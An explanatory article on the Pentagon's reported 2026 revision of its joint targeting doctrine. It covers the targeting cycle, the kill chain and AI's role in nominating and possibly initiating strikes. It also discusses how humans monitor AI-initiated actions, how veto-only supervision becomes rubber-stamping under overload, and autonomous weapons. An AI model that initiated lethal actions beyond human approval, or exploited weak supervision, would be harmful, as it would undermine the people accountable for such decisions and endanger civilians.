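# The Pentagon's 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine and the role of AI in choosing strike targets

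## How does the US military choose what to strike, and what is targeting doctrine?

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on an internal document, that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) had revised its doctrine for choosing strike targets. The Pentagon approved the new text in April and has not published it. The change opens the way to wider use of artificial intelligence in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

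Military targeting means deciding what to act against, in what order and by what means. The US armed services do this together through a standing procedure called joint targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), or JP 3-60, is the publicly available manual that describes this procedure for every US command. The revised doctrine is a later edition of this manual.

A target is "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary". Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, lists the five types in the Pentagon's target development standards: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual targets such as a website. Under the same standards, a terrorist network is the adversary, not a target, but a front company that ships lethal aid for the network would be a target. Acting against a target may involve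 jamming or a cyber operation instead of bombing.

### What doctrine can and cannot authorise

The law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, ranks highest alongside US domestic law, and no policy, rule of engagement or order can legalise an attack that the law forbids. Policy from the president and the secretary of defense ranks next, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Rules of engagement apply law and policy to operations by setting out when US forces may open fire or continue firing, and they can be stricter than the law. Commanders then order particular units on particular missions within those limits.

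Law, policy directives and orders bind the people under them. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces should operate, and it gives way to all three. In the preface to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to follow doctrine unless, in their judgment, exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. The Joint Chiefs have since softened that wording. According to a notice on *Joint Doctrine Home*, their web page for these manuals, doctrine since 1 January 2019 "constitutes official advice", and the commander's judgment "is paramount in all situations".

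A sentence in JP 3-60 about AI starting an action therefore doesn't give a commander permission to let AI do so. The commander would still need a system that satisfies Pentagon policy, rules of engagement that allow its use, and a lawful target. Doctrine sets the normal way of working. Officers train on it, staffs divide up their work by it, and it takes precedence over the separate manuals of the Army, Navy and other services. Planners probably have less need to justify a method that is already in the manual, so new wording can change practice without changing anyone's legal authority.

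### From an objective to an approved target

Targeting is divided into two categories by timing. Deliberate targeting produces planned targets, which the staff know exist and have prepared an action against. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which the staff did not select in time or did not expect to find, and it usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations. The same object can fall into either category.

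In a hypothetical case, the United States is at war with a coastal state, and a satellite image shows a new antenna, generator truck and control cabin on a hill above the shore. It looks like an early-warning radar. The hill is bare apart from a farmhouse down the road. Under JP 3-60, the radar site would go through a six-phase cycle, though the phases often overlap and staff may return to an earlier one.

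The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in the operation, is responsible for phase 1. The commander sets objectives and priorities, lists the actions that forces may take against targets, and decides who else may approve them. Here the objective is to open the coast to US aircraft within a week.

The intelligence staff does most of the work in phase 2, target development. Analysts first study the system the object belongs to, in this case the enemy's air defences. They ask how much the system depends on this radar, how soon the enemy would feel its loss, and how quickly a crew could repair or move it. An analyst opens an electronic target folder for the site and fills it with images, coordinates and evidence of what the site does. A targeting officer (the manual's word is "targeteer") then selects aimpoints. For a precision weapon, an aimpoint is a position measured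 in three dimensions. Destroying only the control cabin might disable the radar as reliably as destroying everything on the hilltop.

Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the object has the function that analysts ascribe to it. An antenna on a hill, for example, might serve civil aviation or weather forecasting. Vetting is optional. Commanders ask for it when they see a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use, and they keep the authority to strike even if the result is unfavourable. Every candidate target goes through validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Aftergood quotes the standards' warning that a failure of due diligence at this stage can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic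 repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

If the radar passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on a certain weapon. The intelligence staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places like hospitals, schools and embassies. Putting a target on the list does not order an attack on it. Target development is the work of showing that something is a lawful and useful target, and engagement is the use of force or other means against it. Different people do the two jobs, which may be days or months apart.

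In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists calculate which weapon, and how many, would have the wanted effect on the target, and compare that with options such as jamming. Trained and certified staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, in this case whoever lives in the farmhouse. These estimates rely heavily on models, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff ruled that nobody may authorise a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where civilians may die. If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's threshold, the decision moves up to the secretary of defense or the president.

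In phase 4, planners assign aircraft, munitions and sensors, and present a draft list of targets in order of priority. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves, rejects or changes the list. Intelligence staff may object that the radar is more useful intact, because its signals reveal how the enemy's air defences work. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces and advises the commander, who makes the decision. Because the radar is mobile, the commander approves it as an on-call target, meaning that an action is ready but not scheduled.

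In phase 5, the unit assigned the strike does its own detailed planning and then carries out the attack. Phase 6, combat assessment, measures the result and informs the next round of targeting. The whole process takes days, so in an air campaign the staff usually have at least five daily tasking orders in progress at once, from one whose results they are assessing to one for operations 72 hours or more ahead.

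### The kill chain

Phase 5 contains a shorter sequence of steps, commonly called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a planned strike these steps mainly confirm earlier decisions, but for a target of opportunity nearly all the work happens during them. On the third night of the invented war, the radar is no longer on the hilltop, so the military has to go through these steps to strike it.

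*Find.* A drone picks up a radar signal in a valley six kilometres inland. An intelligence analyst judges whether the detection could be a target, needs more watching, or is of no interest.

In the *fix* step, the analyst points more sensors at the valley, compares the signal and image with the target folder, and positively identifies the radar. The analyst also determines its exact location and estimates how long it will stay there.

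*Track.* The drone's operator keeps the radar in view. If the operator loses it, the process returns to the fix step, or perhaps the find step.

The *target* step has the most requirements. Operations staff validate the target again. Specialists make a new civilian-harm estimate, because the first one was for the hilltop and the valley has houses in it. The targeting officer proposes a weapon and an aimpoint, the lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and someone clears the airspace of friendly aircraft. Then the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike.

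In the *engage* step, an aircrew must receive and understand the order. Identification continues up to and during the attack. If the crew sees that the vehicles belong to a civilian weather service after all, they must break off the attack.

*Assess.* Video from the aircraft or the weapon gives a first indication of hit or miss.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but they accept less detail. A target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. When the system that detects a target can also attack it, as an armed drone can, one aircraft can carry out the entire chain. The find and fix steps may happen almost together, and the target and engage steps may follow with "much abbreviated" coordination and approval. US doctrine allowed this shorter process well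 before anyone proposed letting AI start an action. The process depends on commanders deciding their priorities and tolerance for risk beforehand.

Damage assessment continues after the aircraft has left. The first report, due one to two hours after information arrives, covers physical damage, such as the fallen antenna visible on video. Analysts grade their confidence as confirmed, probable or possible, and must allow for decoys and faked damage. The second report, due within four to six hours, covers whether the radar still works. Signals analysts listen for it, and others estimate how long a repair would take. The third, a daily report, covers the whole air-defence system. Even if the strike hit its target, neighbouring radars may have closed the gap and kept the coast from being open. Staff normally wait for these fuller reports before recommending a second attack, although a confirmed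 miss can justify one at once.

### In the loop and on the loop

In the radar story people make every judgment. Software can take over a good deal of that work, and four terms describe how much.

A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets for people but does not fire weapons itself. The main American example is Palantir's software platform, the Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as a "data-fusion and decision-support program". In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed all targeting automation as decision support. They encouraged commanders to automate steps of the targeting cycle where possible, but said automation was "not a replacement for human thinking" and warned targeting officers against relying on it for expertise. For example, if a system pulls in weather data automatically, someone might make a risky decision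 using outdated figures that no forecaster has checked.

An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. For example, a drone might circle over the coast, recognise the signal of an enemy radar and dive on it, even though nobody chose that particular radar. Usage of the term varies. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, describes autonomous weapons as selecting targets and taking lethal action "with varying degrees of human involvement", which could include weapons that wait for a person's approval.

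The other two terms describe the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person must start or approve each action before it happens. For example, software recommends a strike on the radar, but the missile stays on the aircraft until an officer agrees. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless the sailor supervising it switches it off. If the person does nothing, because they are busy, unsure or too late, the first kind of system doesn't fire and the second does.

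Both terms apply to individual steps, not to a whole operation. Software might redirect the drone's camera by itself during the find step while an analyst watches, but still need an officer's approval for the engage step. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His promise covers the last decision before the shot, but doesn't specify how much of the finding, identifying and ranking a machine may have done by then.

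## What did Bloomberg report about the revised doctrine?

Almost everything the public knows about the wording of the revised doctrine comes from a 25 June article by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

Other outlets repeated different parts of the article. Amoussou summarised it in French for a news site in Benin. Life.ru, a Russian news site with state funding, published a translation of the longest sentence from the document in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), as did the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Wondrasek (2026) mixed several short quotations in English with his own conclusions in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, which he wrote for a software company's blog in September, more than two months after Manson's article.

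### AI that starts actions

In the best-known passage, in Wondrasek's English, the drafters foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in contrast to today's arrangement, in which people start actions. Amoussou and Sputnik both give the same contrast. In the usual terms, this would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

The contrast slightly simplifies present practice, because warships' defensive guns can already fire by themselves. But it matches the 2018 edition for most of the targeting process.

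The doctrine describes a transition to such systems as a possibility. Sputnik's Chinese text refers to a possible transition, Life.ru's Russian text refers to principles that allow for one, and Amoussou writes that the doctrine envisages such systems. Wondrasek makes a stronger claim, that the doctrine "moves the human from initiating strikes to monitoring AI-initiated ones", which treats a change the drafters foresee as one they have already made. None of the four gives a date for the transition or names a weapon or a command that would go first.

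It is also unclear what counts as an "action". It could mean turning a drone's camera towards a suspicious signal, adding a radar site to a list of candidate targets, or firing a missile at the site. Amoussou comes closest to an answer when he writes that AI could launch certain steps of the process, but he doesn't say which. "Monitoring" is just as unclear. The published fragments don't show how many systems one person would watch, how long that person would have to object, or whether the system would pause for an answer. Wondrasek writes that monitors would hold "veto authority at machine speed", but he doesn't quote the doctrine for this, and none of the other three accounts contains a similar claim.

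### The possible need for fully autonomous systems

In another passage, the drafters went further, writing in Life.ru's translation that the speed of future combat and adversaries' progress in AI may require the armed forces to begin using fully autonomous systems. Life.ru presents this as a direct quotation from the document. Sputnik has nearly the same sentence in Chinese, without quotation marks, and Amoussou and Wondrasek leave it out.

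None of the four accounts gives the original English, so "fully autonomous" is a translation back into English. It is probably close to the original wording, because the Russian and Chinese terms both plainly mean that. The agreement between Life.ru and Sputnik is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, since both are Russian outlets and may have used the same translation.

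The sentence is a conditional forecast. Its stated reasons are the pace of war and the progress of rivals, not that autonomous systems would identify targets more accurately or harm fewer civilians. It doesn't require anyone to buy or use such a system, and as doctrine it couldn't override Directive 3000.09. It could still affect what officers prepare for. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *JP 3-60 Joint Targeting and U.S. Targeted Killings*, military planners search doctrine when they write plans for possible wars, cite it and mark where they depart from it.

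The published wording doesn't make clear what the drafters meant by "fully autonomous". Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon system may still have a person monitoring it who can stop it. If the drafters were using that definition, this passage and the one on monitoring could describe the same kind of system. If they meant systems that nobody monitors, this passage describes a later stage.

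### Faster operations, and the warnings that go with them

The drafters expect AI to save time, and Wondrasek quotes the aim to "increase the tempo of operations". According to Amoussou, they think AI could speed up the handling of information and the preparation of operations, while military commanders keep authority over decisions. On that account, most of the time saved would be in analysis and planning before a strike. Wondrasek instead describes shortening the "sensor-to-shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and concludes that the person who starts the action becomes the bottleneck.

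The two accounts imply different risks. If software builds the target folder for an enemy radar in minutes instead of days, the commander gets it sooner and can still take an hour to read it. But if the military wants to shorten the time between detection and firing, it could cut that hour of reading. Manson's report, as others relay it, doesn't establish which time saving the drafters had in mind, and they may have wanted both.

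The text also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The 2018 edition had a similar warning about automation. If Wondrasek's short quotation is representative, the new wording would still allow heavy reliance on AI as long as someone oversees it. The warning's effect would then depend largely on how well people can oversee a system built to work faster than they do.

Elsewhere the drafters acknowledge that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". Wondrasek adds that they give no ethical guidelines for dealing with these dilemmas. He must have taken this claim about the whole document from Bloomberg or inferred it, since he writes that only the 2018 edition is available to read. Even if he is right, the omission would not be very surprising in a targeting manual, because the Pentagon sets its rules on autonomous weapons separately.

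### Civilian harm mitigation

The revised doctrine also covers civilian harm mitigation, meaning measures to reduce civilian deaths, injuries and damage. The evidence is thinnest here, because Wondrasek reports that the material exists but doesn't quote any of it. He points out that it appeared only weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

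Nothing published shows that the school strike prompted the new material, though drafters could have added a passage late. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attributed the revision to several years of work, and the strike took place only in February 2026. The 2018 procedure already included estimating civilian harm before an attack. Someone would have to compare the two texts line by line to find out what changed.

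The Pentagon's ability to carry out such measures was in dispute at the time. On 30 April Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, why he had cut by 90% the division that helps US forces avoid targeting civilians. Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had an "ironclad commitment" to preventing civilian deaths, PBS reported, and he told another senator that it had "every resource necessary". If Gillibrand's figure is right, the Pentagon had far fewer specialists to put such guidance into practice when it approved the new text.

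### How the Joint Staff and the Pentagon replied

Two officials responded to Bloomberg. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes to the targeting doctrine came from many years of comprehensive study that drew on lessons from a range of situations, according to Sputnik, which has the fullest version of the reply, in Chinese. Amoussou adds that the document takes account of advances in AI.

The reply mainly confirms that the doctrine changed, because the spokesperson referred to "our" changes to it. Bloomberg is therefore no longer the only source for the revision. In the versions that Amoussou, Life.ru and Sputnik give, the spokesperson didn't dispute the wording Bloomberg published and didn't explain which actions AI might start or what a monitor would have to do.

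In the other reply, a defence official said that the AI tools the Pentagon uses do not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders keep control of every engagement.

The Pentagon used almost the same words that day in a press release announcing Agent Network, a set of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), these agents will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for commanders. In the release, the Pentagon said Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike. The official who answered Bloomberg was therefore probably repeating a standard line, and may not have been addressing the new passages.

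That line describes the military's tools in June 2026, whereas the disputed passages are about tools it may use later. Both can be accurate, because the Pentagon could have no system that selects and strikes targets by itself and still have a manual that prepares officers for one.

Agent Network is supposed to offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", so the official's assurance is also true only if proposing a target doesn't count as selecting it. Software could then search thousands of images, discard most of the objects in them and present five candidates, and the Pentagon would still say that the officer who picked one had selected the target. This is a reasonable use of the word and fits the usual idea of a decision-support system, but the officer never sees the objects that the software discarded.

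### Public assurances that people decide

Senior figures had been promising human control for months before Bloomberg's report. Admiral Cooper promised on 11 March that humans would make the final decisions, including "what not to shoot and when to shoot", as quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. He also praised AI tools for reducing work that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. In the same month, Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that the US military does not let AI decide on its own to strike human targets, according to *Trump* (2026) by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

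In an interview with *Time* magazine in early April, President Donald Trump answered a question that, according to Fakti, was about strikes on human targets. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, as quoted in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026). He called it a decision "that a president has to make -- assuming he's competent". His answer is hard to apply to ordinary targeting, because a president personally approves very few strikes. Neither Lee nor Fakti mentions an order making his answer a rule for the officers who approve the rest.

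At a hearing on 30 April, Hegseth assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions," Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Hegseth told Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, that humans are kept in the loop when AI is involved in military decisions. He also named "targeting cycles" at the hearing as one of the areas in which AI gives the military an advantage.

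Gillibrand told Hegseth she had not yet heard from him "that you will not allow AI to make final targeting determinations". His statement that AI "is not making" lethal decisions doesn't answer her, because it describes only current practice, which the Pentagon could later change.

The hearing was on April 30, so the Pentagon had either already approved the revised doctrine or would do so within hours. Lee and Lyngaas both covered the hearing, and neither reports any mention of the doctrine. Bloomberg's article appeared eight weeks later, so senators without access to the internal text could not have questioned Hegseth about its passage on AI starting actions.

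The Pentagon's written statement is harder to reconcile with the new doctrine than anything Hegseth said. In May an official told CNN that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* includes the same statement. In its strict sense, "in the loop" rules out a system that starts actions while a person monitors it. The Pentagon may be using the phrase more loosely, for any arrangement in which a person has some part. The statement would then be compatible with the doctrine, but it would be a much weaker assurance than it appears.

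David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, proposed a different test. He told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the important difference is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". A system that starts an action while a person can still stop it is hard to place in either category.

### What remains unknown about the text

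Four other accounts relay the quoted wording, and Manson's article is their only source for it. Amoussou, Life.ru and Wondrasek credit Bloomberg, while Sputnik credits Western media. Amoussou, Life.ru and Sputnik published within a day. None of the four reports having seen the document, so their readers couldn't tell if Manson had left out a qualifying sentence next to one of her quotations. The officials' replies support her report that the doctrine was revised, but they don't confirm individual phrases.

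The passages' location in the manual is also unknown, and it would affect how much weight they carry. A sentence about AI in the chapter on the targeting cycle would guide daily work, while the same sentence in a discussion of future technology would be closer to a forecast. The passage on fully autonomous systems is worded conditionally, which would suit a discussion of future technology.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon issued an edition between 2018 and 2026. Wondrasek describes the 2018 edition as the only public one, but there could have been a later internal one. If so, some of the passages that seem new compared with the 2018 text may be several years old rather than added in April.

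It is also unclear whether the document is classified. Amoussou calls it internal and unpublished, and none of the four accounts describes it as secret. A related targeting manual was unclassified but labeled "For Official Use Only", which marks a document as written for readers inside the department, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The revised doctrine may well have a similar status, but that would not explain why the Pentagon has withheld it after making the 2018 edition public.

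The Joint Staff has released an earlier edition of the doctrine in response to a freedom-of-information request. Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, requested the edition that followed the 2007 one and received a complete, unredacted copy in 2013, 154 days later.

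## What could "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" mean in practice?

The reported phrase is unclear about which actions AI would start, so it could describe three quite different changes. AI might start staff work, such as opening a target folder. It might add targets to the list and match them with weapons unless a person objects. Or it might start the attack itself, leaving a person to call it off.

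### AI starts staff work

Suppose software that compares satellite images detects a new antenna on a hill above the shore, though nobody asked it to search there. The software redirects a surveillance drone, opens an electronic target folder and adds coordinates, images and a provisional label, "early-warning radar". The analyst on night duty gets a message and can cancel any of these actions.

Here the AI starts actions during target development and in the find and fix steps of the kill chain, and the person who used to start them monitors instead. If the analyst does nothing, the drone still films the hill and the target folder waits in a queue. People must still validate the target, choose a weapon and approve a strike.

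The analyst can undo most of what the AI has done by deleting the folder and sending the drone back. But the drone may have left a convoy that nobody can find again. Someone who opens a finished folder marked "early-warning radar" may also accept that label instead of judging for themselves what the antenna is.

This would be a modest change. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already encouraging commanders to automate steps of the cycle, and AI agents have since become common in the Pentagon's everyday work. More than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a Pentagon statement relayed by Fudan University in Shanghai. Directive 3000.09 would mostly not apply, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, according to the text annotated in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*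 (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012.

### AI nominates targets unless someone objects

On the third night of the war, the radar reappears in the valley. Software matches its signal to the folder, ranks the radar above eleven other candidates, assigns it a bomb on a jet already in the air, and enters the radar and the bomb in the plan. The targeting officer has ten minutes to object.

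In the target step, staff validate the target and propose a weapon. The AI now starts this work and the officer monitors it. If the officer is busy, the radar goes into the plan with a bomb assigned to it. Someone must still order the attack, so Admiral Cooper's promise that humans make the final decision would hold.

But that final decision would matter more than it does now, because the commander who gives the order might be the first person to consider the radar, with the jet a few minutes away. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that even in the ordinary arrangement, it is "already far too late" by the time an AI asks a person to approve or veto a specific strike. Their criticism would be stronger if the earlier choices had also gone through because nobody objected.

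The commander can take the radar off the list at any time before the jet releases its bomb, but this becomes more disruptive as other plans come to depend on the strike. If bombers are due to fly through the gap it would open in the enemy's radar cover, cancelling the strike means rerouting them.

Two years before the revision, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, expected it to take five years for the US military to become comfortable using AI even to recommend the best weapon or order of attack, according to *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning* (Manson, 2024). He warned that if something went "horribly wrong" in an automated mode, people would stop using the technology for a long time. Nomination by default would go further than the recommendations he described.

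It is also hard to classify under the Pentagon's definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon system may find targets, point them out, prioritize them and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them. An officer who studies the radar before ordering a strike on it has clearly selected it as a target, but it is much less clear that an officer has selected forty targets by not objecting to them and then approving the whole plan at once. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the directive also doesn't make clear how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

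### AI starts the attack

In the most far-reaching version, a loitering munition (a drone with a warhead) circles over the valley, searching for a target. It detects the radar's signal, matches it to a stored pattern and dives. An operator in a command post sees an alert and an abort button.

At the engage step, the operator now watches the strike instead of starting it. If the operator does nothing, the munition hits whatever is sending the radar signal. If it dives from 3,000 metres at 100 metres per second, the operator has 30 seconds to find out whether the vehicles belong to a civilian weather service, or whether a family is sheltering beside them, which the signal would not show.

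The abort button works only before impact and while the radio link is working. Without that link, the munition shares a problem with landmines. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Air Force lieutenant colonel Dean Korsak described landmines as "difficult to control or recall" once in place.

Weapons like this have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could already detect, attack and destroy radar emitters. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company markets it as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack each potential target. Users can therefore choose whether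 the same machine needs an operator's approval to attack or attacks unless an operator vetoes it.

AI could also act against a target without explosives, for example by jamming the radar as soon as it started transmitting. An operator monitoring the software could switch the jammer off after noticing a mistake. The enemy might learn something from the jamming, but the people in the valley would be unharmed, and the action would be far easier to reverse than a missile strike.

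### Why the default matters

If a system needs a person's approval to strike, it holds fire when that person doesn't respond, but if the person can only veto the strike, it goes ahead. This difference matters when people are tired, overloaded, or cut off by jamming. It matters little if an officer studies every case carefully and answers in time, because the officer should reach the same decision either way, given the same information.

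The number of targets is likely to overload the people monitoring the system. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is about one target every 17 seconds. Processing a target doesn't mean striking it, but somebody has to check the results.

Suppose software nominates 5,000 targets in a day and staff have time to review 1,000. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 2% of the nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch half of the wrong ones they review and pass every valid target. Of the 1,000 reviewed, 20 are wrong and 10 of those get through. If approval is required, those 10 are the only errors that go forward, but the 4,000 unreviewed nominations have to wait, and 3,920 of them are valid. If people have only a veto, the unreviewed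 nominations go forward too, so all the valid targets go forward along with 90 wrong ones.

Neither default is therefore safer in every situation. Requiring approval means missing some opportunities, while relying on a veto lets through errors that nobody has examined. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under time pressure, which would make the veto even weaker. The choice should depend on which mistake is worse and whether it can be corrected. Killing a family by mistake can't be undone, but a radar that survives tonight can usually be targeted again tomorrow, unless aircraft due over the coast before then depend on its destruction.

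Some arrangements fall between the two. For instance, a system could pause when its link fails, or need approval only when houses are within a certain distance of the target. Directive 3000.09 already has a similar safeguard. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop, or ask an operator before continuing.

### Defensive weapons that already work this way

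The US military has decades of experience with weapons that fire by themselves under human supervision, nearly all of it in defence against missiles and aircraft. Scharre names Aegis and Patriot as systems with modes that differ in autonomy.

The simplest example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the Navy has mounted on warships since 1980 as a last defence. The crew decides when to put it in automatic mode, sets limits such as the range of speeds that counts as a threat, and can order it to hold fire. Within those limits, the gun searches for targets, tracks them, fires, corrects its aim and checks whether it has hit, without further orders.

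Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles to protect a much larger area. Its crew sets rules in advance for which radar tracks the system may attack, based on details such as speed, altitude and heading. In some modes, a person must order each launch. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at any track that fits the rules unless the crew stops it.

The Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground, offer a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at whatever it classifies as a threat, and the operator's job is to intervene if the classification is wrong.

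In all of these systems, people make the most important decision beforehand, when they set the limits and turn on the automatic mode. This is a real form of control, and it may be the only practical one against an incoming missile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship in five seconds. If the crew had to approve defensive fire and hesitated, the missile could sink the ship.

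Incoming missiles are also unusually easy to recognise, because few civilian objects fly low and very fast straight at a warship. The missile is itself an attack, and shooting it down over open water usually endangers few bystanders. The automatic mode may need to run for only minutes.

Even so, these systems have hit friendly forces. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had just released, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Patriot batteries killed allied airmen in 2003.

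The radar in the valley lacks most of the features that make missile defence manageable. Its signal can show what kind of transmitter it is, but not always who is using it or whether civilians are nearby. The limits an operator sets can also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the operator's approval still extends to a search for individual tanks. Civilians may also have moved into the area in the meantime.

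The defensive systems therefore show that the US military can accept a human veto in place of human approval, and Pentagon policy has special provisions for these systems. They are weak evidence that the same arrangement would work for choosing targets on land, where targets are harder to recognize and there is often time to wait.

### Which reading do the reported passages favour?

Some evidence suggests that the "actions" are staff work. Staff work makes up most of the targeting cycle, and the benefits Amoussou describes come mainly before a strike. The reported passages also don't mention weapons or engagement, which they probably would if the drafters had intended to let AI open fire.

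Still, if the phrase covered only staff work, it would not fit well with the contrast the drafters reportedly draw with today's rules, under which people start actions. By June 2026 the Pentagon was already announcing agents that scan intelligence continuously, without a request for each search. "Action" may also mean more than staff work, because the 2018 edition often uses the word for something forces do to a target, such as bombing or jamming it, and the revised text may have kept that usage.

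The separate passage on fully autonomous systems also suggests that "actions" could include attacks. The stated reason for these systems is the speed of future combat, which matters most in the last minutes before a shot. If the two passages belong together, the drafters may have been describing a progression from people starting actions, to AI starting them under supervision, to systems that need no supervision. But nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the passages appear next to each other, and "fully autonomous" could also refer to defensive weapons or unarmed vehicles.

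Officials were using similar language before the revision. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in February 2024 Colonel Matt Strohmeyer described a move from human-driven decisions to "human-supervised actions". At the same event, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop each time an autonomous system makes a decision. The drafters may have put this general idea into a manual without deciding how it would apply to each step.

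The likeliest explanation seems to be that the phrase covers the whole targeting process and leaves open AI-started attacks, though the earliest uses would probably be in staff work and nomination. The engagement reading has some basis. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already in testing, and Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule for it. These plans make AI-started attacks more plausible as a future practice, but they can't establish what the drafters meant in April.

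The doctrine could settle which actions AI may initiate by listing them. A House proposal quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* similarly lists the functions it covers, including target development, weaponeering (choosing the weapon and how to use it) and engagement recommendation.

The drafters would also have to define monitoring. Annett and Giordano note in Breaking Defense (2026) that there is "no clear standard" for how much human involvement is enough. If the doctrine let AI open target folders and nominate targets but required an operator to approve each engagement, AI could not start an attack. It could if the doctrine let the system engage unless the operator intervened, and the text would then need to specify how long the operator has to intervene and what happens when the link to the operator fails.

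## What does AI already do in US targeting?

Software already starts some of the early work in US targeting. The Maven Smart System searches drone video and satellite images without being prompted, marks possible targets and puts them on a map. People then choose which ones to pursue and whether to strike them. If the revised doctrine's language about AI starting actions refers to staff work, it partly describes something US forces had already done for years.

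### From drone video to every command

Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In a statement to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls analysts who spent sixteen-hour days in front of the feeds (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers trained computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, to pick out the moments when something of interest appeared.

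The project's founding director, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, had already helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan in 2011. Lawfare reports that combining scattered records on the platform revealed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

US forces were using Maven's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir took its place. Maven is still the name of the whole programme, which includes Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System.

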